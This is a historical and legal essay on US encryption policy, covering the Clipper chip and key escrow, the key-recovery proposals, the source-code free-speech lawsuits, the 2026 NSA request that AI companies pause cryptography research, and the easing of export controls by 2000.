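Public-key encryption had freed users from relying on a third party to deliver or guard their keys. According to Kehl and colleagues, Diffie complained that key escrow brought the third party back, and that it was now the government. Some commenters told NIST that a government agency could not act as an independent escrow agent. The attorney general chose NIST, which had issued the standard, and the Treasury as the escrow agents. This is unlikely to have reassured the commenters, because both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI.

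Key escrow was dangerous even if officials acted in good faith. Sessions had warned the White House that the list of chip keys would give access to every Clipper device. A thief could use the list to decrypt Clipper communications, and the police could no longer decrypt them if the government lost it. Splitting the list between two agencies reduced the danger but left a gap at the factory. NIST acknowledged that the chip's designers had not planned for two-party control, so the agencies had to rely on supervision while the full key was being loaded.

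Many critics thought the voluntary scheme would not stay voluntary. Five industry organisations and 200 individuals asked for guarantees that Clipper was not a first step towards banning other encryption. They had reason to worry. Jarvis and Martin found that the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time. When Clipper was announced, the White House left the question of legal restrictions to a policy review and said it was not promising every American "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". By February 1994 it was saying it had no intention of restricting encryption within the country, but this policy could not bind a later administration or Congress.

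The critics' fear followed from a weakness in the plan. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose encryption to which the government held the keys when so many alternatives were on sale. NIST answered that the government wanted to make escrowed encryption widespread and affordable. This answer had some merit, because criminals talk on ordinary telephones even though they know the police can tap them, but it applied mainly to careless criminals. To reach the careful ones, the government would have had to make the alternatives hard to get.

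### Foreign customers

A foreign company had even less reason to buy Clipper. American users could at least turn to American courts and wiretap law, but a German manufacturer would have been buying a telephone whose keys were held by a foreign government with a large intelligence service. The rules for intercepting calls abroad were also less clear than those for domestic wiretaps. The Justice Department said it would decrypt such calls lawfully but might not publish the procedures.

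Export relief was therefore worth much less than it seemed, because American firms did not expect foreigners to want the product it let them sell. By March 1994 the Software Publishers Association had found 152 foreign products that used DES, so customers who distrusted Clipper could buy one of those instead. Landau and colleagues thought the European Community was unlikely to adopt the standard while Skipjack remained secret.

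Computer companies expected to need one line of products with Clipper for customers who dealt with the US government and another for everyone else. The 40-bit rule had already forced many of them to make two lines. They particularly worried that if a large agency such as the Internal Revenue Service adopted Clipper for dealing with the public, every American customer would want compatible equipment.

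Opinion in the industry varied. Cylink, which sold about $30 million of encryption equipment a year, said it could easily supply Clipper instead to customers who wanted it. James Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, said key escrow would not hurt his company even if it became the norm, because corporations that wanted real privacy would use a system whose keys the government did not hold.

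### Comments, opinion and sales

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard: 22 from government organisations, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Kehl and colleagues write that only two of the 320 were positive. NIST did not publish a count of supporters, but it said that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, which is consistent with that figure.

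These comments came from people who cared enough to write, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation collected and forwarded 225 of them. More than 80 percent of those from industry and individuals repeated the foundation's points. The industry comments are more informative because some came from the companies that would have had to build the products. Seven federal organisations also complained that NIST had proposed the standard without explaining how the escrow system would work, and one refused to support it because replacing its equipment would cost too much.

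By March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed the chip, according to a CNN/Time poll that Kehl and colleagues cite. Few of them can have known much about encryption, so their answers probably depended heavily on how the pollsters described the chip. Still, the poll and a petition against Clipper with more than 50,000 signatures suggest that opposition extended beyond specialists.

Sales were the most direct test of demand. In February 1993 the FBI planned to buy 9,000 AT&T devices at about $1,000 each, roughly half what it was paying for comparable secure telephones. Two months later the White House mentioned only "several thousand", and Blaze later described the government's commitment as a significant quantity. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage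 for over ten years. No other company released a full product based on the system, and AT&T eventually sold the division that made the telephones.

Escrow was not the only reason for the poor sales. A $1,000 attachment that worked only if the other person had one too was never likely to sell in large numbers, and the established American makers of secure telephones each sold only about $10 million worth of equipment a year. AT&T had withdrawn its DES model, so nobody can compare sales of the same device with and without escrow. But the plan depended on Clipper becoming the standard, and it did not come close. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Spread over 9,000 telephones, the running cost alone would have been nearly $1,800 a year for each one, more than the price of the telephone.

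### Matt Blaze's discovery

In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the escrow while keeping Skipjack's protection, because the 16-bit check value was too short to stop them. The *New York Times* reported the finding before Blaze had formally published it. Kehl and colleagues call the finding the "final death blow" to Clipper.

The flaw mattered less in practice than that suggests. Landau and colleagues thought it mattered for electronic mail but probably not for the secure telephones then in use, which were the only Clipper products on sale. Baker, quoted in *A history of backdoors* (2015), objected that Blaze's paper did not question the security the chip offered its users. He was right, but the government was giving the public a powerful cipher in exchange for guaranteed access, and Blaze had shown that some users could take the cipher without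 giving the access. The discovery also embarrassed officials who had been asking the public to trust a secret design. Buyers, however, had already been rejecting Clipper for a year, for reasons that a longer check value would not have changed.

### From key escrow to key recovery

The administration tried to keep its access to encrypted communications while dropping the features that buyers disliked most. Since August 1993, NIST had been asking software companies to help it devise an escrow system that did not need a special chip. Meanwhile, the NSA was extending the hardware from telephones to computers. In April 1994 it ordered at least 22,000 Tessera cards, credit-card-sized devices that could encrypt electronic mail and used the same kind of escrow.

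The next proposals, in 1995, dropped both the secret cipher and government custody of the keys. Companies could export products using an algorithm of their choice, with keys of up to 64 bits, if private agents certified by the government held copies of the keys. Opponents called this "Clipper II". A private agent might be harder for officials to abuse than a government database, but it would still have to hand over keys when the law required, and the 64-bit keys were much shorter than Skipjack's 80-bit keys.

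On 12 July 1996 the White House announced a further version, which it called key recovery. "Trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys, and users could also get back keys they had lost. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's working group on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials now marketed the system as something everybody would want. Companies did need a way to recover the keys to encrypted files, since losing a key could mean losing the files. They had no such need for telephone calls, because the participants had already heard them. The police wanted the keys to calls too, so the commercial case for key recovery covered only part of what the government was asking for.

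The administration then used the export rules to make firms cooperate. In October 1996 Gore offered temporary permission to export 56-bit products, but only to firms that committed to building and selling products with key recovery. Approval would last six months at a time, and a firm that made too little progress could lose it. On 15 November President Clinton completed the package by moving most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls.

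After trying to attract buyers with Clipper, the government was now putting pressure on sellers, and at first this seemed to work. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed the Key Recovery Alliance in October, and it grew to more than fifty members. But membership is poor evidence that the industry accepted key recovery. Joining committed a firm to little, while the right to export 56-bit products was valuable immediately. Bidzos, whose company was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that the FBI's proposal was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". In an interview decades later, he said that some members had wanted to help and others had just not wanted to refuse the government outright.

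### The experts' report of 1997

The most thorough technical criticism came from Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The eleven authors included Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaigning group with industry funding, had brought them together. They examined what it would take to give governments access to keys on the proposed scale, leaving aside the argument over liberty and security.

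Abelson and colleagues objected to key recovery partly because they judged such a system "enormously complex" and "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Clipper had involved a single chip, one factory and two federal agencies. Key recovery was supposed to cover many kinds of software from competing companies, with private key holders and compatible arrangements in other countries. Each key holder would have to confirm that a request, possibly from a foreign police force, was genuine, find the right key among an enormous number, and release only that key.

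They also argued that key recovery would make encryption less secure for everyone who used it. Normally, reading the messages of a thousand people means defeating the protection of each one. If a single organisation holds all thousand keys, one break-in or one bribed employee may be enough. Splitting each key between organisations, as Clipper did, helps, but the parts still have to be combined whenever the police use the key. Without key recovery, two telephones can destroy a session key as soon as a call ends, so nobody can steal it later. A recovery system has to preserve some way of getting that key back, so a thief who breaks in years later may be able to decrypt recordings of old calls.

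The costs would also be widely spread. Companies would have to design and test the recovery features, and key holders would need secure premises and trustworthy staff for as long as anyone might ask for a key. Abelson and colleagues expected "substantially increased costs to all users of encryption", even though the police would investigate very few of them.

Nobody had built a key recovery system of this size, so these predictions rested on engineering experience rather than a record of failures. The claim about security is still hard to dispute, because an extra way into a system gives attackers more to aim at. But Abelson and colleagues could not show by technical argument that the loss of security outweighed the benefit of catching criminals. As Jarvis and Martin argue, officials needed only a system whose weaknesses they were willing to accept. The report did force them to defend that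 choice. Jim Dempsey, who joined the Center for Democracy and Technology that year, recalls that the report stopped the government from simply asking people to trust that it knew what it was doing.

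## Government control of research and source code, and the free-speech lawsuits

Export licences and key escrow dealt with finished products. From 1977 the government also tried to control encryption at an earlier stage, when it existed only as research papers, patent applications and source code, the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program. This raised a problem under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Research papers are plainly speech, and plaintiffs in three lawsuits in the 1990s argued that source code is too. The courts left that question partly open.

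### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography*. He wrote as an ordinary member and did not mention the agency. The munitions rules covered arms and technical information about them, and he warned that authors who published work on encryption, or presented it at an international meeting, might need a State Department licence.

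The society left its authors to deal with the problem. Hellman was due to present work with two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, at a conference that October. Stanford's lawyer was prepared to defend Hellman but worried about the students, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood silently beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman stopped mailing their RSA paper to the thousands of people who had written to request it, and resumed only after the university took legal advice.

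The Senate committee that examined DES concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, but researchers still did not know what the rules allowed. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel privately advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional if the government used them to stop private scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography. Requiring a licence before publication is a "prior restraint", which American courts treat with more suspicion than punishment afterwards. The State Department left the rules in place.

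Patent law gave the government a more direct power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can, at a defence agency's request, forbid applicants to publish or discuss an invention, even one developed without public money. In spring 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai, who had developed a cheap voice scrambler with friends in Seattle. Both men went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government withdrew Davida's order that June and Nicolai's in October.

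In a public speech in January 1979, NSA director Bobby Inman said that unrestricted publication on cryptography could damage both of the agency's missions, and suggested a legal power to restrict a limited part of it. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then convened a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary review instead of a law. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida dissented because he saw no need for any restraint.

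Some researchers submitted their papers and others never did. The arrangement could not stop anyone determined to release a paper. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Merkle, by then an employee, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer who later co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), got a copy and posted it on the internet.

### The NSA's request to AI companies

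In 2026 the NSA again sought influence over cryptography research outside government, this time research that uses AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the agency's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The public learned of the request only in December.

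VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that officials sought a pause because the companies had told them their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei was not sure that every company had agreed to pause.

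On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. The statement does not contradict the reports of a pause, because a company could pause new research and still run such tests.

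The day before, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose company sells encryption products, had objected to slowing discoveries that threaten systems in use. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose such discoveries, because the systems' owners need time to repair them.

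By that distinction, the 2026 request goes further than the voluntary review of 1981, under which a paper could be delayed but nobody was asked to stop working. The agency's draft rules would go further still, according to Geo News, requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and giving the NSA a first look at significant findings. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. In a similar case in 1987, the Patent Office, at the US Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers who had already described their invention at conferences. It withdrew the order within weeks.

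The NSA is in a stronger position than it was in 1981 because it needs the agreement of a handful of companies instead of hundreds of academics, and these companies have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. VandeHei reports that the agency already examines unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds.

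The case for secrecy is also stronger now. Davida and Nicolai had designed ways to protect messages, so suppressing their work would have left the public less protected. The AI companies found ways to attack systems that people still use, and keeping an attack secret protects those people until they switch to something else. Both companies plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. Secrecy would therefore be most useful for a limited period, although anyone who has recorded old messages could still try to read them later.

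How long secrecy can last depends on whether others make the same discovery. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a case in which secrecy helped. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The recent weaknesses look harder to keep secret, because two companies found such weaknesses independently. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. By some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

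### PGP

By the early 1990s a single programmer could give strong encryption to the public. Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer and peace campaigner in Colorado, was writing a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to encrypt email and files. In January 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding clause calling on communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain the readable text of messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP before Congress could make this a requirement. In June a friend uploaded it to American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and people abroad soon had copies.

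For each message, PGP generated a new key, encrypted the message with it, and then encrypted that key with the recipient's RSA public key. In the first version, Zimmermann had designed the message cipher himself, and it turned out to be weak. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write a second version, which replaced it with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. They released this version outside the United States in September 1992, little more than a year after the first, and Americans could legally import it.

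In February 1993 US customs investigators questioned Zimmermann, and federal prosecutors in California spent nearly three years considering whether to charge him with exporting munitions without a licence. The case would have been difficult to prosecute because Zimmermann had not sent the program abroad himself, and officials had never clearly said whether putting software on an American server counted as exporting it. In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charges and gave no reasons. So no court ruled on whether publishing encryption software on the internet was a crime, and other programmers could not safely assume they would escape prosecution.

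PGP's supporters also found a lawful way to send it abroad. The government did not restrict the export of printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program, so the controls added work but did not keep the software from going abroad.

### Karn and the floppy disk

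Phil Karn, the engineer who had been testing the licensing system with formal requests, took this difference between paper and disk to court. Early in 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption algorithms, including DES. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and in May the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

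It explained that the disk held each program in a separate file, ready for a computer to turn into working software, while a reader of the book would first have to type in or scan the code. That difference is real, but it amounts to some hours of clerical work, which would not have stopped a foreign government or a company.

Karn sued in September 1995 and lost the following March. Charles Richey, a federal judge in Washington, held that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a rule has to pass only a moderately demanding test, and Richey was unwilling to second-guess officials about the danger to national security. In January 1997 an appeals court sent the case back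 because the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of most encryption exports. The government loosened its rules in 2000, which ended the dispute before any court gave a final answer.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, devised an encryption system called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper and wrote out in source code. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, and it told him he would need a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, with EFF's support. He argued that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to discuss it at conferences (quoted from the record in Mark and Scher).

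Marilyn Hall Patel, the district judge in San Francisco, ruled for him three times:

- **April 1996:** Source code is speech, so the case could go ahead.
- **December 1996:** The State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.
- **August 1997:** The Commerce Department's new rules had the same defect.

Patel compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, which also convey ideas to people trained to read them. According to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Patel even suggested that object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, was a protected language.

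In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one but on narrower grounds. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which cryptographers use to explain their ideas precisely to one another. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did. The majority replied that code can control a computer and still be a means of communication.

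The panel then applied the rules for prior restraints. A government that requires permission before speech must set clear limits on officials' discretion, decide promptly, and allow quick review by a court. The encryption rules let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security, set no firm time limit for the whole process, and offered no review by a judge. The panel therefore objected partly to how the government issued licences, and a system with deadlines, definite standards and appeals might have survived.

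In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor, which ended its force as precedent. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, and the case continued until October 2003, when Patel dismissed it after the government said it would not enforce the disputed provisions against him. She told him to return if the government made a concrete threat. This history differs from the accounts of Rozenshtein, who writes that the State Department settled, and of Mark and Scher, who write that the government withdrew.

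Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put several encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export a printed chapter of his textbook containing source code but required a licence for the electronic version. A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that encryption source code mainly performs a function. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, which programmers use to convey information and ideas to one another.

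The same opinion allowed judges to consider what encryption code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back so that the district court could examine the rules issued that January, but it did not declare the export rules unconstitutional.

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to release | Main ruling on free speech | Standing of that ruling |
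|---|---|---|---|
| Karn | A disk of source code from a published book | District court, 1996: the controls were lawful | Appeals court sent the case back in 1997 |
| Bernstein | A paper and source code for Snuffle | Appeals panel, 1999: the licensing system was unconstitutional | Withdrawn, so not a precedent |
| Junger | Source code on a course website | Appeals court, 2000: source code is protected, but the state may have good reason to regulate it | Binding on federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

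### "Code is speech"

The courts decided much less than the slogan "code is speech" implies. The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases. The only appeals ruling that struck down the licensing system stood for less than five months. The appeals ruling that survived left the government free to defend its rules. All three plaintiffs wanted to release source code that people could read. No court held that a company had a general right to export finished encryption software, the kind of product Netscape and Microsoft were selling.

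Later courts have nonetheless borrowed the reasoning in *Bernstein*, and Rozenshtein describes how they have limited it. In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit cited the case when it held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and restricted speech only incidentally. Treating code as speech therefore determines only which test a judge will apply, and the government can still pass that test.

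Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised *Junger* at the time, thought that even this went too far. If code is speech because it is the most precise way to convey how it works, the same is true of a padlock, since handing someone the lock teaches them more than a description would. Yet nobody thinks that selling padlocks is speech, so conveying information about itself cannot be enough to make an object speech. The argument is weaker against Bernstein, because cryptographers write source code partly for one another to read, whereas locksmiths do not exchange locks to discuss their ideas.

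### Source code, model weights and access to AI

The free-speech argument came up again when the US government began to consider controls on AI models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In 2024, civil-society organisations and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the source-code cases when they warned the Commerce Department that controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment.

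Rozenshtein thinks those cases support the opposite conclusion. A programmer can read a few lines of source code and see the idea in them, but even an expert cannot tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it by computer. People rarely use weights to communicate with each other, and the main purpose of weights is to make a machine do something. In this respect they resemble object code, which the *Bernstein* panel expressly left out of its ruling.

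One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can deserve protection even if nobody can read it unaided. Researchers do download weights to study how models work. Rozenshtein answers that the primary use of weights is still to operate a model. That seems right for most downloads, but it makes protection depend on how people use the weights. A researcher who publishes a small model for others to study would then have a better claim than a company releasing a commercial one. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might release weights as a political protest, in which case the government would have to justify its restriction. A limit on weights might also prevent people from using a model at all, which could violate the users' rights. He thinks the second exception would seldom apply, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and don't need the weights.

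Mark and Scher likewise think that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. They think it probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which engineers write in a readable programming language and discuss with one another. A court might still give a company's commercial code less protection than an academic's. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a developer from publishing a model than from publishing a paper on how to build one.

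EFF took the opposite side in June 2026, after the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models and the company shut both models down for everyone. EFF argues that such controls raise the same free-speech concerns as the encryption controls, because people need access to powerful software to communicate and create. It also objects that the government imposed the controls on one company without clear and fair standards.

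EFF overstates its precedents when it says the courts established that code is speech, because it omits that the opinion in its best-known victory was withdrawn. But its argument differs from the one Rozenshtein rejects. The June order stopped people from using the models, whether or not they had the weights, and so came close to his exception for users' rights. Mark and Scher also lend EFF some support. They expect courts to protect text that a person produces with an AI model, much as courts protect other speech made with tools, and they note that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. *Bernstein* gives good support to the complaint about standards, because the panel objected above all to officials' unlimited discretion. These arguments would be strongest for Americans who lost access and weaker for foreigners abroad, whom the First Amendment generally does not protect.

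A February 2026 ruling suggests how such a case might turn out. Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, had fought New Jersey for eight years over its right to distribute them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the Third Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that computer code could be protected speech but ruled against the company because it had not shown that its own code was expressive. Bernstein could meet that requirement by pointing to cryptographers who read source code. A company that wanted to publish model weights would have to show who reads them and what they learn, and Rozenshtein thinks the claim fails on this point.

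Controls on research would be much harder to defend. If a law classified private AI research, Mark and Scher expect that a court would treat the law as a prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A working attack on encryption that banks still use might meet that standard. It would be hard to argue that everything the NSA's draft rules might cover also meets it, especially since the AI companies and the government have said the known weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

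A court can consider these questions only if someone sues. Karn, Bernstein and Junger each asked for permission, received a formal refusal and sued. An AI company that agrees to a private request has no refusal to challenge, and its researchers would find it hard to sue the government over their employer's decision. The NSA's voluntary arrangements may therefore restrict more research than a law could, as long as the companies cooperate.

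## Why the government gave up most of the controls by 2000

The Clinton administration lifted most of the export controls in four steps between September 1998 and October 2000. Congress had not passed a law requiring it to, and the courts had not ordered a general relaxation. Officials who had warned for years about the spread of strong encryption made the change, and people who took part still disagree about why.

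### From 56-bit keys to keys of any length

Before the first step, firms could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop key recovery. They could sell encryption of any key length to financial institutions in 45 countries, but to few other foreign customers.

On 16 September 1998 Vice President Gore ended the key recovery condition. According to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), firms could also sell encryption of any strength to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies almost everywhere. In the same 45 countries as the banks, they could sell it to insurers, health organisations other than drug manufacturers, and online merchants, who could use it only to protect transactions with their customers. The government reviewed each product once, and the firm could then ship it without a licence for each sale.

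The government relaxed the controls less for other companies abroad. In the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President, Deputy Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1998), William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said the government would normally approve sales to commercial firms in 42 countries if the product was "recoverable". Such a product let the police or others get the readable text without anyone storing a spare key.

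Exactly a year later the administration replaced most of these categories with a general rule. Under the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), firms could export encryption of any key length to any private customer outside seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but needed a licence for anything more specialised. Foreign nationals in the United States no longer needed a licence to work on encryption for American firms. Until then the law had treated sharing the technology with them as a "deemed export", as if the technology had left the country.

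Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and the final rule of January 2000 was less restrictive, especially for source code. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), anyone could post freely available source code on the internet without a review, provided they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. They did not have to check who downloaded it. Firms could also ship a product to private customers 30 days after submitting a complete review request, unless the bureau told them otherwise.

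The fourth step copied the European Union, which in 2000 eased exports among 23 countries. In the January rule, the government had promised not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage if this happened. In October the Department of Commerce (2000) allowed firms to sell nearly all encryption products to any customer, including governments, in the EU and eight other countries as soon as they had submitted the product for classification. The exemption did not cover tools for breaking encryption. The same rule also exempted from review goods, such as refrigerators and washing machines, that used encryption only for short-range wireless links.

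| Export after October 2000 | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| Freely available source code, posted online | Send the bureau a copy or the web address |
| 56-bit products and 64-bit mass-market products | Send the bureau a description, then ship |
| Most products, to any customer in the EU or the eight other countries | Submit the product for classification, then ship |
| Retail products, to any customer in most other countries | Pass a one-time review |
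| Other products, to private customers in most other countries | Pass a one-time review |
| Other products, to governments in most other countries | Obtain a licence |
| Products for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria | Comply with the existing restrictions |

### What officials insisted on keeping

Four cabinet-level officials set out the new policy in a report to the president, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999). They said three controls had to stay: a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a licence for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

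In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), reporters asked John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, why the government wanted to know where a product had gone once it was abroad. He answered that the agencies needed to understand which products were in use so that they could develop tools to deal with them. Another reporter asked why sales to governments still needed a licence. William Daley, the commerce secretary, began to talk about foreign policy, and Hamre said the licence was needed "because we insisted on it".

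The reviews and reports could not keep strong encryption from most foreign buyers, but they gave the NSA information about how American products worked and who was buying them. Intelligence officials had given up much of their power to refuse exports in return for this information. They received less information after the October 2000 rule ended reports on browsers, e-mail programs and other common desktop software.

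### Counting foreign products

American firms had long argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, their trade body, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, kept a running survey from that year and had found 656 foreign products in 29 countries by December 1997.

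In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) brought the number of known foreign encryption products to 805, from 35 countries. They posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. At least 167 products used algorithms stronger than DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada. The producers also included Iran, one of the seven countries to which American firms could not sell.

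The survey had obvious weaknesses as evidence about the market. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group lobbying for looser rules, paid for part of it, and two of the five authors worked for a security software company. A count of products also gives a program with a dozen users the same weight as a market leader. The researchers concentrated on finding new products and updated only some of the old entries, so the total may have included discontinued products.

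But the industry's argument did not require 805 good products, because a foreign customer who could not buy strong encryption from an American firm needed only one acceptable substitute. Hoffman and colleagues described nine foreign suppliers with large customers, and eight of the nine suppliers already sold encryption stronger than DES. One of their laboratories had also bought foreign products over the years and judged them, on average, about as good as American ones.

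An earlier study, by the Commerce Department and the NSA in 1996, was more cautious. The agencies reported that American software still dominated world markets and that all the major producing countries controlled encryption exports to some extent. They thought some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed, but accepted that these products could still take sales from American firms, because customers could not measure the strength of encryption and went by the label.

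### How much business American firms were losing

According to Kehl and colleagues, experts were projecting by the mid-1990s that the controls would cost American companies billions of dollars. Such projections depended on guesses about how fast online business would grow and how many customers would choose a product for its encryption. Evidence of sales already lost was weaker, though the industry had a good example in one German company.

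Brokat, founded in 1994, sold software for internet banking. The browsers that Netscape and Microsoft exported gave German banks only weak encryption, and Brokat offered them stronger encryption. By 1998 it had half the European internet banking market and enough American customers to justify an office in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department, whose members came from industry, universities and law enforcement, cited Brokat in 1998 to argue that the controls put much more than encryption sales at risk, because a customer who went abroad for encryption might buy the rest of the system there too.

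Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, had a product that depended even more directly on the American rules. It passed web traffic from a browser limited to 40-bit keys through a separate program that encrypted the traffic with a 128-bit key. The export rules had created a market for strengthening the encryption in American software, and American firms could not freely sell into it.

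The same committee said the harm to American industry was "palpable", though it said differences between countries' controls were only one of several factors in commercial success. Nobody in government seems to have tested the industry's larger claims. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin that because nobody would rely on the NSA for market research, "nobody looked too closely" at the argument that foreigners would never accept key escrow.

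### The National Academies and Congress

In 1996, an independent National Academies committee on cryptography also recommended that the government relax export controls progressively without abolishing them, starting by letting firms export DES. Its report concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. Officials could not easily dismiss the report as the work of industry, because a former deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Dam, chaired the committee and its members included people from the intelligence world.

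Marc Rotenberg, who ran a Washington privacy group at the time, remembers the committee's report as very influential. Policy did move in the general direction it recommended, but officials followed its most specific recommendation too late to do much good. The administration did not allow DES exports without the key recovery condition until September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a DES key.

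The industry's allies in Congress had tried to change the law throughout the decade. Representative Maria Cantwell, from Microsoft's home state of Washington, introduced a bill in November 1993 to free most mass-market encryption software from export controls. The administration opposed it, and Cantwell gave way in July 1994 after Gore promised in a letter to study the controls and work with industry on a more acceptable form of key escrow.

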